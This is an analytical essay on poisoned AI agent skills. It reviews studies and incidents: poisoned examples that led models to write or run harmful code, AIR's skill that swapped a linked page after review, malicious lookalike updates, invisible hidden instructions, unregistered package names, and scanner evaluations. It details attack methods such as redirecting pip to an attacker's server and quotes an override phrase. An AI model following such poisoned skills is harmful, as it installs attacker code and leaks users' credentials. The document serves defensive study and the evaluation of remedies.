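A skill with a poisoned example doesn't have to contain any instruction to do something wrong. Developers train models to refuse instructions that conflict with what the user wants, including openly malicious ones. With a poisoned example, the agent writes and runs code because of the user's request, and the example only influences what the code contains.

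Some payloads were in code blocks, which an agent adapts into a program. Others were in configuration templates, which hold settings for other programs. An agent may copy a template unchanged, and the harm may come much later, when another program reads the settings.

### The test skills and the request

Security experts wrote 81 of the skills by hand. These skills covered 15 kinds of attack, drawn from more than 150 real incidents and mostly matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 then generated variants, bringing the total to 1,070. Almost half of the skills (47.5%) tampered with the supply of software packages. The next largest group (11.9%) stole environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

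The experiment ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, in both Claude Code and OpenHands, another coding agent framework. GPT-5.4 ran only in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only in Gemini CLI. Qu and colleagues describe Claude Code as having several layers of protection around the model, whereas OpenHands relied on the model's own training.

Every test began with the same routine request, in which the user asked the agent to process a file with the tool the skill described and said the job was urgent. The researchers assumed the agent had already found and loaded the skill, so their results do not account for the chance that a user would never install it.

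They sorted each run into one of four outcomes: the agent refused, it wrote the harmful code without running it, it ran the code, or the run ended in a technical error.

### Results

All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the 1,070 runs in each setup. The last column excludes runs that ended in errors.

| Framework and model | Refused | Only wrote the code | Ran the code | Error | Ran the code, errors excluded |
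|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 81.9 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 56.4 | 6.4 | 27.1 | 10.1 | 30.1 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 | 71.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 9.8 |
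| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a success range of 11.6% to 33.5%. This "bypass rate" counts both the runs where the agent only wrote the harmful code and those where it also ran it. The direct execution rate, the share of all trials in which the agent ran the code, ranged from 2.3% to 27.1%. Code that the agent wrote but didn't run has done no damage yet, but it could if the user runs it later.

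The abstract also contrasts its range with a rate of 0% for plain malicious instructions. Qu and colleagues report that 0%, a direct execution rate, only for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the best-defended setup. The comparable rate for poisoned examples is 2.3%, or 25 runs out of 1,070. A difference of 25 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance, so the poisoned examples did work better than plain instructions, but by much less than the abstract suggests.

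Most of the attacks Sonnet 4.6 executed looked like routine setup work. In Claude Code, 18 of its 25 executions tampered with package supplies or other configuration. It ran none of the 82 skills that sent data out over the network, while MiniMax-M2.5 ran 19.5% of them.

### The difference between Claude Code and OpenHands

GLM-4.7 had a direct execution rate of 2.4% in Claude Code, where it ran the harmful code from 26 skills. With the same skills in OpenHands, which has fewer safeguards, the rate was 27.1%, or 290 skills. The model had refused 219 of those 290 in Claude Code.

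In Qu and colleagues' table, Sonnet 4.6 ran code from 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands, so the framework seems to have had a large effect on whether the code ran. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the framework made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6. They base that conclusion on the five skills that went from a refusal in Claude Code to execution in OpenHands. So few changes mean that the framework hardly affected refusals. But if both sets of figures are right, at least 78 of the 115 were skills whose harmful code Sonnet 4.6 had written in Claude Code but not run.

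The comparison cannot show which safeguard mattered, because the two frameworks differ in many other ways, including how they present skills to the model and how often their runs fail. Two later studies support the broader point that the result depends on both the framework and the model. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 155 attacks delivered through skills and the files around them. The attacks succeeded against the model GLM-5.1 in 50.3% of cases in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, but for MiniMax-M2.7 the success rates in the two frameworks were almost equal.

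In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models in their makers' own frameworks and in a third framework, OpenCode. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often in OpenCode than in Claude Code (35.1% against 27.4%), but attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded less often in OpenCode than in Codex (76.1% against 86.3%). To know what a skill will do, a reviewer therefore has to know which agent will load it.

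### What the scanner missed and what every model ran

The researchers also checked the 1,070 skills with SkillScan, a scanner that examines a skill without running it. They credit the scanner to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with their paper. SkillScan flagged 90.7% of the skills and missed the other 99. Of those 99, 27 (2.5% of the whole set) also got past a model's safety training.

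Qu and colleagues do not say which model the 27 got past, or how many of them led to execution. They also do not report how many harmless skills SkillScan would have flagged. Without that number, the 90.7% is little evidence of the scanner's practical value, since a scanner that flagged everything would score 100%. The figure also does not carry over to other attacks. The best scanner setup that Ning and colleagues tried caught 55.6% of the attacks that were already in the skill when the user installed it.

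In Claude Code, all three models ran the harmful code from only one of the 1,070 skills. Its payload was a nine-line script that changed the settings of pip, the program that installs openpyxl in Example B, so that pip would also look for packages on a server the attacker chose, and trust that server. The script didn't steal or delete anything, and any harm would come later, when somebody installed a package. The study counted the script as executed once the agent had changed the settings.

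Many companies run their own package servers, and new employees often have to add one to their settings. All three models treated the change as this kind of setup. Sonnet 4.6's reply to the user even included the server's address and mentioned that the new setting skipped a security check, which should have been enough to stop the agent.

### Weaknesses of the study

In two of the eight setups, more than 60% of the runs ended in errors such as timeouts. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rates for those setups conservative, because they count runs that ended in errors as failed attacks. But the 11.6% at the bottom of their headline range comes from one of these setups, Codex with GPT-5.4. Among the Codex runs that finished, the bypass rate was 29.7%, higher than in Gemini CLI or any of the Claude Code setups. That figure is also uncertain, since the runs that ended in errors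 may have differed from those that finished. The same uncertainty applies to MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, which ran the harmful code in 72% of its finished runs.

Ning and colleagues point out that the 1,070 skills descend from 81 originals and share much of their attack logic, so one defence might stop many of them at once. Because the skills are related, the paper's confidence intervals, which treat each skill as an independent test, are too narrow. For Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 3.4%.

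Some refusals may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense. Qu and colleagues print one reply they counted as a refusal, in which GLM-4.7 said it lacked permission to read the input file, observed that the skill did not seem to process such files, and asked for clarification. A user who granted the permission and repeated the request might have got a different result.

Sonnet 4.6 sorted the runs and was also one of the models under test. Two experts checked a tenth of the sample without seeing Sonnet's ratings, and they agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). That is reassuring overall, but a tenth of the 25 executions behind the 2.3% figure is only two or three runs. The researchers' other checks support the execution figures better. They repeated each apparent success at least three times, kept it only if most of the repeats agreed, and reproduced the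 executions in isolated containers.

However, the researchers did not rerun the trials that ended in refusal. A malicious skill that succeeds one time in five would therefore usually count as a failure under these rules, even though it could harm many people if thousands installed it. The paper also gives two values, 0 and 0.3, for the setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs.

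The comparison with plain instructions is weak because Qu and colleagues tried only one simple form of them. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) had already tested plainly harmful instructions in skills, such as orders to delete files or send phishing emails. Agents carried these out in 35.8% to 75.3% of runs, depending on the model, and in 61.0% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 may be better at refusing, or the instructions Qu and colleagues used may have been easier to recognise. They concede that a stronger comparison might narrow the gap. Their experiment shows that examples can work where one kind of instruction fails, but not that examples are generally more effective.

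No person reviewed the skills as a prospective user would, which is the most important omission for the question of whether reading a skill can show that its examples are safe. The researchers aimed, in part, to produce payloads that could evade human review, but the two experts only checked the judge's ratings. The researchers therefore did not measure how many of the 1,070 skills a careful person would have rejected.

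### Later tests and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same skills. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the experiment's method for comparison, but measured only whether an agent selected the poisoned skill.

The closest independent test, by Ning and colleagues from June 2026, included 879 attacks on 71 skills. They used a program instead of a model to check whether the harm had occurred, for example whether a particular file had changed. In 687 of the attacks, the payload was in the skill from the start. These attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and 86.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 in Codex. In the April experiment, the direct execution rates for the same pairings were 2.3% and 3.8%.

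Much of this gap probably comes from how the two groups built their attacks. Ning and colleagues put payloads in files that agents opened in at least 30% of ordinary runs, and used realistic tasks instead of one generic request. They had a coding agent tailor each attack to its skill, then tested the candidates on these same two pairings and discarded the faulty ones, including many with unconvincing cover stories. Their attacks also included harmful scripts and written instructions as well as examples. The June figures are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve with one carefully made skill, while the April figures are a better guide to what mass-produced skills achieve.

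Across six agents, the user still got a correct result in an average of 48.1% of the runs where one of these attacks succeeded. A correct result, such as a good spreadsheet, is therefore poor evidence that the skill used to produce it was safe.

The evidence is mixed on whether the successors to the models in the April experiment are safer. In the June tests, the attack success rate was 27.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, about half the rate for Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.5 it was 81.4%, barely lower than for GPT-5.4.

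*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models that October. In 60 of its tasks, agents could inspect and replace skills that someone might have tampered with. Sonnet 4.6 both finished the user's task and fulfilled the attacker's goal in 17 of the 60. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each did so in two. GPT-6-Luna never did both, but it finished only 19 tasks. These tasks did not depend on copying poisoned examples, so they give only indirect evidence that newer models would do better in the April experiment.

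### Unread and unreadable harm

The harm in a skill is *unread* if its files contain enough for a knowledgeable person to recognise the danger, but nobody has done so. It is *unreadable* if the same files could lead to a harmful or a harmless result, depending on something outside them.

To tell the two apart, suppose that every tool and server outside the skill's folder is not malicious and works correctly. If the example would still do harm, the harm is in the text. The source of Thompson's login program was harmless by this test, because an uncompromised compiler would have turned it into a safe program. An example that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger has harm in its text, because a shell and Python interpreter that work correctly would carry out the theft as written.

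Most of the payloads in the April experiment were of this second sort. The harmful code was in the documentation, where a reader who opened every file and understood the commands could have found it. These skills would succeed because people skim examples or do not read them at all. The experiment is therefore not an example of Thompson's attack, which escapes even a reader who does everything right.

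Some evidence suggests that the harm was recognisable, although none of it comes from human reviewers. SkillScan flagged nine skills in ten, and the models in Claude Code refused most of them. Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to judge whether skills were safe to install. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and identified most of the ones with malicious instructions.

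"A careful reader could have found it" is still a demanding standard, because the reader must know what a setting does as well as notice it, and some harmful lines look entirely normal. Ning and colleagues describe an attack that consisted of one ordinary data-cleaning step, which made the final report wrong. They class it as intrinsically undetectable. That seems too strong, since someone who traced the step's effect on the data could discover the error from the skill and the user's files alone. But few reviewers would do this, and it would be unfair to call the rest inattentive.

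Sonnet 4.6 processed the line with the package server well enough to summarise it for the user, but misjudged what it meant. Inattention is therefore also the wrong description of what the models did.

### When a visible setting leads to an unseen server

The pip example is the main exception. A reader can see that the setting adds a server, but can't tell from the skill what the server will deliver, as with the live page in Example C. The setting is harmless if an honest company runs the server, but the next installation may be malicious if an attacker does. The text could be the same in both cases, including the address, because a server can change hands or start supplying different packages.

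This exception could cover a large part of the experiment. Tampering with package supplies was the biggest category, with 508 skills, and accounted for 14 of Sonnet 4.6's 25 executions in Claude Code. Redirecting the installer was one of the category's main techniques, though not all of these skills necessarily pointed to an unseen server. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack in which a skill steers the agent's choice of packages. There too, a reader might see the package's name in the skill but not its code.

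Reading is still useful here because the reader can see that someone else would control where Python packages come from. A reviewer can ask why a PDF skill needs that change, and reject the skill if there is no good answer, without knowing what the server contains. This rule would also exclude some legitimate skills, such as one a company wrote for its own staff, unless the reviewer could confirm who ran the server.

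The danger is harder to see after the agent has changed the setting. In the Codex tests, Qu and colleagues found that such files remained after the session and could affect later installations. Suppose a user runs the poisoned skill on Monday, deletes it on Tuesday, and installs spreadsheet-tools on Wednesday. When the agent runs Example B, pip might now fetch openpyxl from the attacker's server. A careful review of Example B would not reveal this, because its two lines are harmless and the harm a reader could have found was in the deleted skill.

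This resembles Thompson's vertical tab, whose number stayed in the compiler after the programmer removed it from the source. The important difference is that pip's settings are in a plain text file, so anyone who thinks to open it can see the extra server. However, that file is outside the folder of the skill under review.

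## Skills whose reviewed text was not what the agent followed

Pip's settings file is one of many things outside a skill's folder that can change what an example does. In several cases from 2026, a careful reviewer could have read a whole skill without seeing the instructions that agents later followed. The attacker had changed a web page the skill linked to, published a new version after the review, or included text that the reviewer's screen did not display.

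### AIR's landing-page skill

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR described brand-landingpage, a fake skill they had built. Its stated purpose was to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Google's design tool Stitch.

The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR found users for the skill. The firm opened a pull request (a proposal to add files to someone else's repository) at a marketplace with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are GitHub's public bookmarks. The marketplace accepted the skill after a few days, and the repository's stars then made the skill look popular. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

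The skill's folder contained no malicious code. Its instructions were to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at an outside link. The link's domain contained the product's name but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to Google's documentation, so a reviewer who followed it would have found nothing wrong. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

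Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that every instruction in the file would be good practice in an honest skill. When a software kit is new and changes often, it makes sense for the agent to rely on the current documentation, install whatever is missing and spare the user the details. But here, they let whoever controlled the documentation page install software on the user's machine without asking.

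A reviewer could have caught the wrong link by looking up the address of Google's tool, which takes a minute, although Hoppe thinks that anyone who did not know the address by heart had no chance of noticing. Even a reviewer who had never heard of Stitch could see that an outside page would decide what the agent installed. But reading the skill could not reveal the harm, which depended on something outside the skill's files. No reviewer could have found the script, because the page did not mention it yet.

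### What the public record confirms

Hoppe traced the pull request and its review on GitHub and found the skill still in the marketplace's repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. The public file confirms that the marketplace accepted the skill, that SKILL.md contained no malicious code, and that the documentation links led to a non-Google domain.

The file cannot show what the linked page contained on a given day or how many agents fetched it. AIR is the only source for the figure of about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses that the script sent back, so the total could include repeat runs by the same person if AIR did not remove duplicates. The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR was about to launch its own managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the report. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill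 passed every security scanner*, repeats the figure but links to The Hacker News for the story, so it is not a second confirmation.

AIR later described the result in stronger terms, writing in *Plugin4Shell*, published that September, that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". Its script had only collected email addresses. A malicious script could have done much more, within the limits of each agent's permissions, but AIR did not demonstrate that on users' machines.

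The exact number matters little, because even one agent that followed the changed page would show that the review had not been enough. Criminals had used the method before AIR did. According to The Hacker News, they had for months submitted clean skills and kept the payload on a site that agents visited only during installation.

Copies of brand-landingpage still link to AIR's domain. If AIR let the domain registration lapse, the next owner could give new instructions to any agent that still had the skill.

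### Copies that turned malicious after gaining users

In August 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, the registry run by the web hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under names easily mistaken for the originals. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies had gained a substantial number of downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys and send them out.

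These attackers changed the skills themselves, whereas AIR had left its skill unchanged and replaced a web page. A reader of the new version could therefore have found the harm, but someone who had carefully read the first version and then accepted an update without reading it would have missed it.

Zenity found that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The number of users may be lower, because one person can install a skill many times. The number of victims may be lower still, because anyone who installed a copy early and never updated it would have only the harmless version. Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed.

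Orca Security researchers found that anyone could inflate install counts at one prominent skill marketplace without logging in, according to AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026). The marketplace scanned a skill when its author first published it and again only when it became popular, so the author could change it in between without triggering a scan. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, another summary of the research, adds that the update command refreshed all of a user's skills together, with no separate review of each one and no way to pin a version. A user who had read every skill before installing it could therefore end up with unread versions of all of them after running the command once.

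Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them have to delete their copies themselves.

Attackers can also change an original skill by taking over the repository it comes from. By AIR's count, such takeovers involved 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents. A user who avoided every lookalike could therefore still receive a harmful update.

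In another campaign, copies of popular coding skills contained a malicious program from the start. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises AIR's November report on them. On 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the program, 413 of them forks (copies of another repository). Reading the instructions would not reveal what the program did, and few people could work it out from the binary. But anyone who listed the files would see a Windows program and could ask why a coding skill needed one.

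### Text that the reviewer's screen does not show

VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, has found skills whose authors hid instructions from human readers. By February 2026 VirusTotal (2026) had analysed just over 3,000 skills, and by October the total in its series of articles had reached 35,878, including skills without hidden text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed that larger analysis. Because the skills were submitted to VirusTotal, they may include a larger share of malicious ones than the registries do, so the collection is a poor guide to how common hidden instructions are.

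A reviewer sees the text that an editor or web page displays, but the model also receives any invisible characters in the file. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this by adding hidden instructions to a real skill from OpenAI. It lists Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models known to interpret such text as instructions.

The files for these skills contain everything needed to recognise the harm, but it goes unread because the editor doesn't display the whole file. A reviewer who assumes that it does can read every visible word with care and still miss the harm. The editor is therefore part of the trusted base for this kind of review, even though the agent never uses it.

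Programmers faced a similar problem in 2021, when Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed Trojan Source, an attack in which source code looks harmless on screen but the compiler processes it as a different program. The attack needed no backdoor in the editor or the compiler. Rust's developers released a compiler that rejected the characters used in the attack by default, and GCC's developers added a warning. GitHub and the editor Visual Studio Code also began flagging the characters.

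The same warnings help a reviewer who opens a skill's original file in one of these editors, but they may not help someone who reads a formatted version on a marketplace's website. Invisible characters are also harder to screen for in skills than in source code. Programming languages have a strict grammar, so a compiler can treat an invisible character as suspect in most places. A skill can be written in any human language, and some writing systems and emoji need characters that are invisible on their own. A framework that rejected all of these characters would also block harmless skills.

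A safer way to review a skill is to run a program that lists every invisible character in it, and to reject the skill if nobody can explain why those characters are there. The agent framework could run the same check when it loads the skill, which would protect users who never open the file.

### The gap between review and use

Operating system programmers have long known a version of this problem as "time of check to time of use". A program checks that a user is allowed to open a file, but the user swaps the file for another before the program opens it. The usual fix is to make sure the program checks and uses the same file. The gap is often a fraction of a second in operating systems, but a skill's review can be months old when an agent uses the skill.

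If the tools on the machine stay the same, the result of running a skill depends on the files in its folder and on everything the agent fetches from outside while following them. A careful review can at best establish that the skill is harmless with the files and outside content as they were at the time of review. The user needs to know whether it is harmless at the time of use, when either may have changed.

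AIR changed *w* but not *d*, while the attackers on skills.sh changed *d*. An attacker who hides text doesn't have to change either one, because the reviewer has judged only the visible part of *d*₀.

Example A in the spreadsheet-tools skill fetches nothing, so only a change to the folder can create this gap. In Example B, a new release of openpyxl could create it too. Writing "openpyxl==3.1.5" in the install command fixes the version of that package but not of et-xmlfile, a small package that openpyxl depends on. A stricter list fixes both packages and gives a hash for each:

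```text
openpyxl==3.1.5 --hash=sha256:(64 characters)
et-xmlfile==2.0.0 --hash=sha256:(64 characters)
```

With a list like this, pip won't install a downloaded package whose hash is missing or different. This would also stop a malicious package server from substituting its own openpyxl, as in the example where a deleted skill had changed pip's settings. But pip would not check a harmful copy that was already installed under the same version number.

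In Example C, replacing the link with a copy of the style rules puts the rules the agent follows in the reviewed text, provided the copy does not tell the agent to follow other links. Reviewing the live page every month would still let the agent follow unreviewed changes between reviews, though for less time.

### Names that nobody has registered

An install command can also name a package that does not exist. Aikido, another security firm, reported skills with such commands in January 2026. The command fails at first, but the Python and JavaScript package indexes let people register unused names. If an attacker registers the missing name, the same command will install whatever code the attacker put in the package.

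A reviewer who looks up the package name, or tries the command in a safe environment, will find that the package is missing. These checks are less useful if an attacker has already registered the name with an empty package, because the command then succeeds and does no harm. TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved, empty package names, which Zenity believed attackers were keeping for later.

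Language models are one likely source of nonexistent names, because they sometimes invent plausible ones. Yuan, Guo and colleagues measured this for skill names in *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026). They gave 15,000 requests for skill recommendations to 12 setups (four language models on their own and eight agents). They counted a name as invented only if they could not find it in any skill registry or on GitHub.

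On average, about 36% of the distinct names that a setup recommended were invented. The rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for a small open model in the OpenCode framework, so the average depends heavily on which setups the researchers chose. The average also counts each name once, however often a model recommended it, so it isn't the chance that any one recommendation is invented.

Attackers can predict some of these names. Across repeated requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name almost eight times in ten. An attacker could make the same requests and publish a malicious skill under a name that comes up often. Letting the models search real skills reduced the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six.

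The study shows that a model's recommendation of a name is poor evidence that anything exists under that name. It does not show how often skills contain install commands for missing packages. The two problems overlapped somewhat, since 851 of the invented skill names matched real Python or JavaScript packages.

Some websites offer documentation for language models in a file called llms.txt, which can have a similar problem. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains. An attacker who claimed one could supply whatever an agent fetched from it.

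Authors also invent placeholder web addresses for their examples without checking whether someone owns them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security firm Manifold found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The skills' authors need not have been malicious, and they could have avoided the problem by using example.com, which is reserved for documentation.

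### Which remedies would have worked

The table assumes that somebody applies each remedy correctly and recognises any harm that it reveals.

| Case | Pin the skill's files | Pin packages by hash | Bundle linked pages | Review the exact bytes in the folder | Review every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's changed page | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copies that Zenity found | Yes, if installed before the change | No | No | Only if repeated after the change | Yes |
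| Hidden text | No | No | No | Yes | No, if the reviewer's screen still hides it |
| Package name registered after the review | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each remedy addresses different attacks, so someone who relies on only one is still exposed to most of them. Package hashes stop the last attack because a package that does not exist has no hash, so an author who tries to add one will discover the mistake.

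Pinning a skill's files blocks later changes, including fixes. If an honest author fixes a dangerous mistake, users with pinned copies keep the mistake until they review the new version. Pinning also keeps anything harmful that the first review missed.

A pin only works if the framework enforces it. In September 2026 AIR reported a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins, which are packages that can include skills. A marketplace could pin a plugin to one reviewed version, but the frameworks did not check that they had received that version. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make them install something else while the pin still appeared to hold. AIR sells a competing marketplace and says its own customers were safe, so its claims about scale call for caution. The flaw was in the four frameworks themselves, and users had to update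 them to fix it.

AIR had no reason to bundle a fixed copy of the page in its folder, since the attack depended on the link, so the marketplace would have had to replace the link with a copy of the page as it was at review, or reject the skill. With the copy, agents would have kept using Google's genuine documentation. A general rule against such links would affect many honest authors too. Firmis Labs, a security company, counted 2,104 skills that fetch untrusted content from outside, about 5% of the 40,059 it scanned.

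Reviewing the exact bytes would also have stopped AIR's attack if the review had covered everything the agent received, not just the folder. A framework could save a hash of each linked page at review and stop whenever the page changed. This would work for documents that rarely change, but many web pages change slightly on every load, and users who get frequent warnings tend to approve them without reading. The marketers and designers who installed AIR's skill would also have struggled to judge a change in software documentation.

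Reviewing an update takes less work if the reviewer reads only the differences between the old and new versions. This method would have suited the copies on skills.sh, because new instructions to collect passwords would stand out among the differences.

ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, records a hash of every skill package and rescans active skills daily, according to the security company Penligent. A daily scan can still leave a harmful update available for hours. It would also miss a change like AIR's, which leaves the skill's folder and hash the same, unless the scanner followed the skill's links.

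Even if the spreadsheet-tools author added the hashes and replaced the link, each user would still need to pin the reviewed version of the skill and check its files for hidden characters. These steps are practical for a small skill, but they take more work than copying two lines into SKILL.md.

### Thompson's first claim without the hidden compiler

AIR's skill supports the weakest of Thompson's claims, that the text alone does not determine what will happen. The same SKILL.md led agents to Google's documentation at first and to AIR's script later. An install command for an unregistered package also has a different effect once someone registers the package, even though the text stays the same.

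The claim fits the other two cases less exactly. The copies Zenity found did something new because they contained new text. In the hidden-text case, the full contents of the file may be enough to explain what the agent did. In both cases, the text the reviewer had read did not determine what the agent did, but the agent's instructions were still in the skill's folder.

None of these attacks needed a subverted translator. Even if AIR's users had rebuilt every program on their machines and checked every compiler by Wheeler's method, their agents would still have fetched the changed page and run the script. The link was also visible, so a reviewer could have noticed that the skill depended on an outside page and refused to accept that dependence. A reader of Thompson's clean login source had no such clue that the compiler was altered.

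The attacks are also easier to undo than Thompson's backdoor, which remained after the compiler's clean source code was restored. If AIR restored the original page, the next agent to fetch it would get harmless documentation, although a malicious script could have left damage on machines that had already run it.

Some of the placeholder domains resemble Thompson's compiler more closely because they were also selective. Ahmed reports that Manifold found their redirects were cloaked, meaning the server sent some visitors to a scam and showed others something harmless. A reviewer could open a cloaked page at the same moment as the agent and see different text. To find out what the agent had received, the reviewer would need a copy saved by the agent's framework.

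## What automated skill scanners can decide

Few users will read every file in a skill, let alone reread them after each update. Registries therefore run skill scanners, programs that check a skill for signs of danger using fixed rules, a language model or both. ClawHub runs several, including SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. SkillSpector builds on the research behind SkillScan, which flagged 90.7% of the poisoned skills in the April experiment.

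### How SkillSpector scores a skill

The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* describes two stages. The first is static analysis, which examines all the files in a skill without running them. In the May 2026 version, this stage had 64 patterns. The simplest search for suspicious wording, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Others parse Python code to find calls that start other programs, or trace whether a password the code reads is later sent over the network. The scanner also looks up the skill's packages in a public database of known flaws.

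The second stage is optional and uses a language model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined a version in which three model-based analyzers check each file for particular problems, such as a mismatch between the skill's description and what its code does. The model then reviews all the findings, including those from the fixed rules, and discards any it cannot confirm.

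Each remaining finding adds 5 points if its severity is low, 10 if medium, 25 if high and 50 if critical. If the skill contains executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3. A score of up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

The score is not a probability that the skill is malicious. One critical finding gives a skill without scripts 50 points and the verdict "caution", while the same finding gives a skill with scripts 65 points and "do not install". The unpinned package in Example B matches a pattern worth 5 points, which alone would leave spreadsheet-tools in the "safe" band. None of the listed patterns describes Example C's instruction to follow a live web page, and no scan could check what that page will contain later.

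NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends a stricter rule than the score. It advises blocking a release after any high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts the risk.

### One firm's two tests

*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a September test at Workloft Labs, a firm that runs a fleet of AI agents. The firm scanned 53 installed skills using only SkillSpector's fixed rules. SkillSpector rated 15 "safe", 23 "caution" and 15 "do not install". Almost all of the skills rated "do not install" were official plugins from the companies that make the agents.

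One of the findings was for prompt injection, but the rule had matched a phrase quoted in a defence against it. The phrase came from a warning that a folder might have a name like "ignore previous instructions" and that the agent should treat such a name as a mere label.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports the firm's larger test in November, which covered 107 units (skills, plugins and sets of configuration files). SkillSpector produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting 5,174 from a single rule that repeatedly flagged packages bundled with two plugins. The firm reviewed all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven accurately described a risk, such as an old skill that told the agent to read a file of passwords directly. The other 269 were false alarms.

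The firm also planted ten malicious skills of its own. Blocking every skill with a high or critical finding, as NVIDIA recommends, stopped nine of them but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless units. The tenth malicious skill was a JavaScript file that sent out environment variables. SkillSpector detected it but rated it medium, because its data tracing does not cover JavaScript. SkillSpector's own score would have let four of the ten through.

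These tests are small and informal. The firm chose the skills, wrote the malicious ones and judged the findings itself. Even for attacks of the same kind, catching nine out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The false alarms are better evidence, because they came from skills that people use.

### Larger evaluations

Several research groups have tested SkillSpector on far more skills, with very different results:

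| Evaluation | How SkillSpector ran | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred and Bob | Rules only, any high finding counts | 9 of 10 | 38% of 107 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules only | 52.0% of 886 | 17.3% of 591 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% of 886 | 22.2% of 591 |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules only, main text only | 0% of 839 | 0.6% of 545 |
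| Koc and colleagues | As ClawHub ran it | 6.8% of 206 | 32.7% of 41,743 |

The 0% comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave SkillSpector only each skill's main instructions. Most of the malicious skills came from Ning and colleagues' collection, where the payload could be in another file. The result is a good reason not to run SkillSpector on SKILL.md alone, but it doesn't reliably indicate how the scanner performs on whole folders.

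The last row comes from *ClawHub Security Signals*, in which Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. Their labels came from the registry's automated review, which relied mostly on GPT-5.5, so the row's figures measure agreement better than accuracy. The "malicious" label usually went to skills in which VirusTotal had detected malware, whereas SkillSpector mainly assessed instructions and permissions. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

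Yang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, with six scanners, three language models and seven collections of skills. Skill-vetter, itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, performed best overall. With the open model Qwen3.6 it flagged 93.0% of the malicious skills and 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never flagged a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

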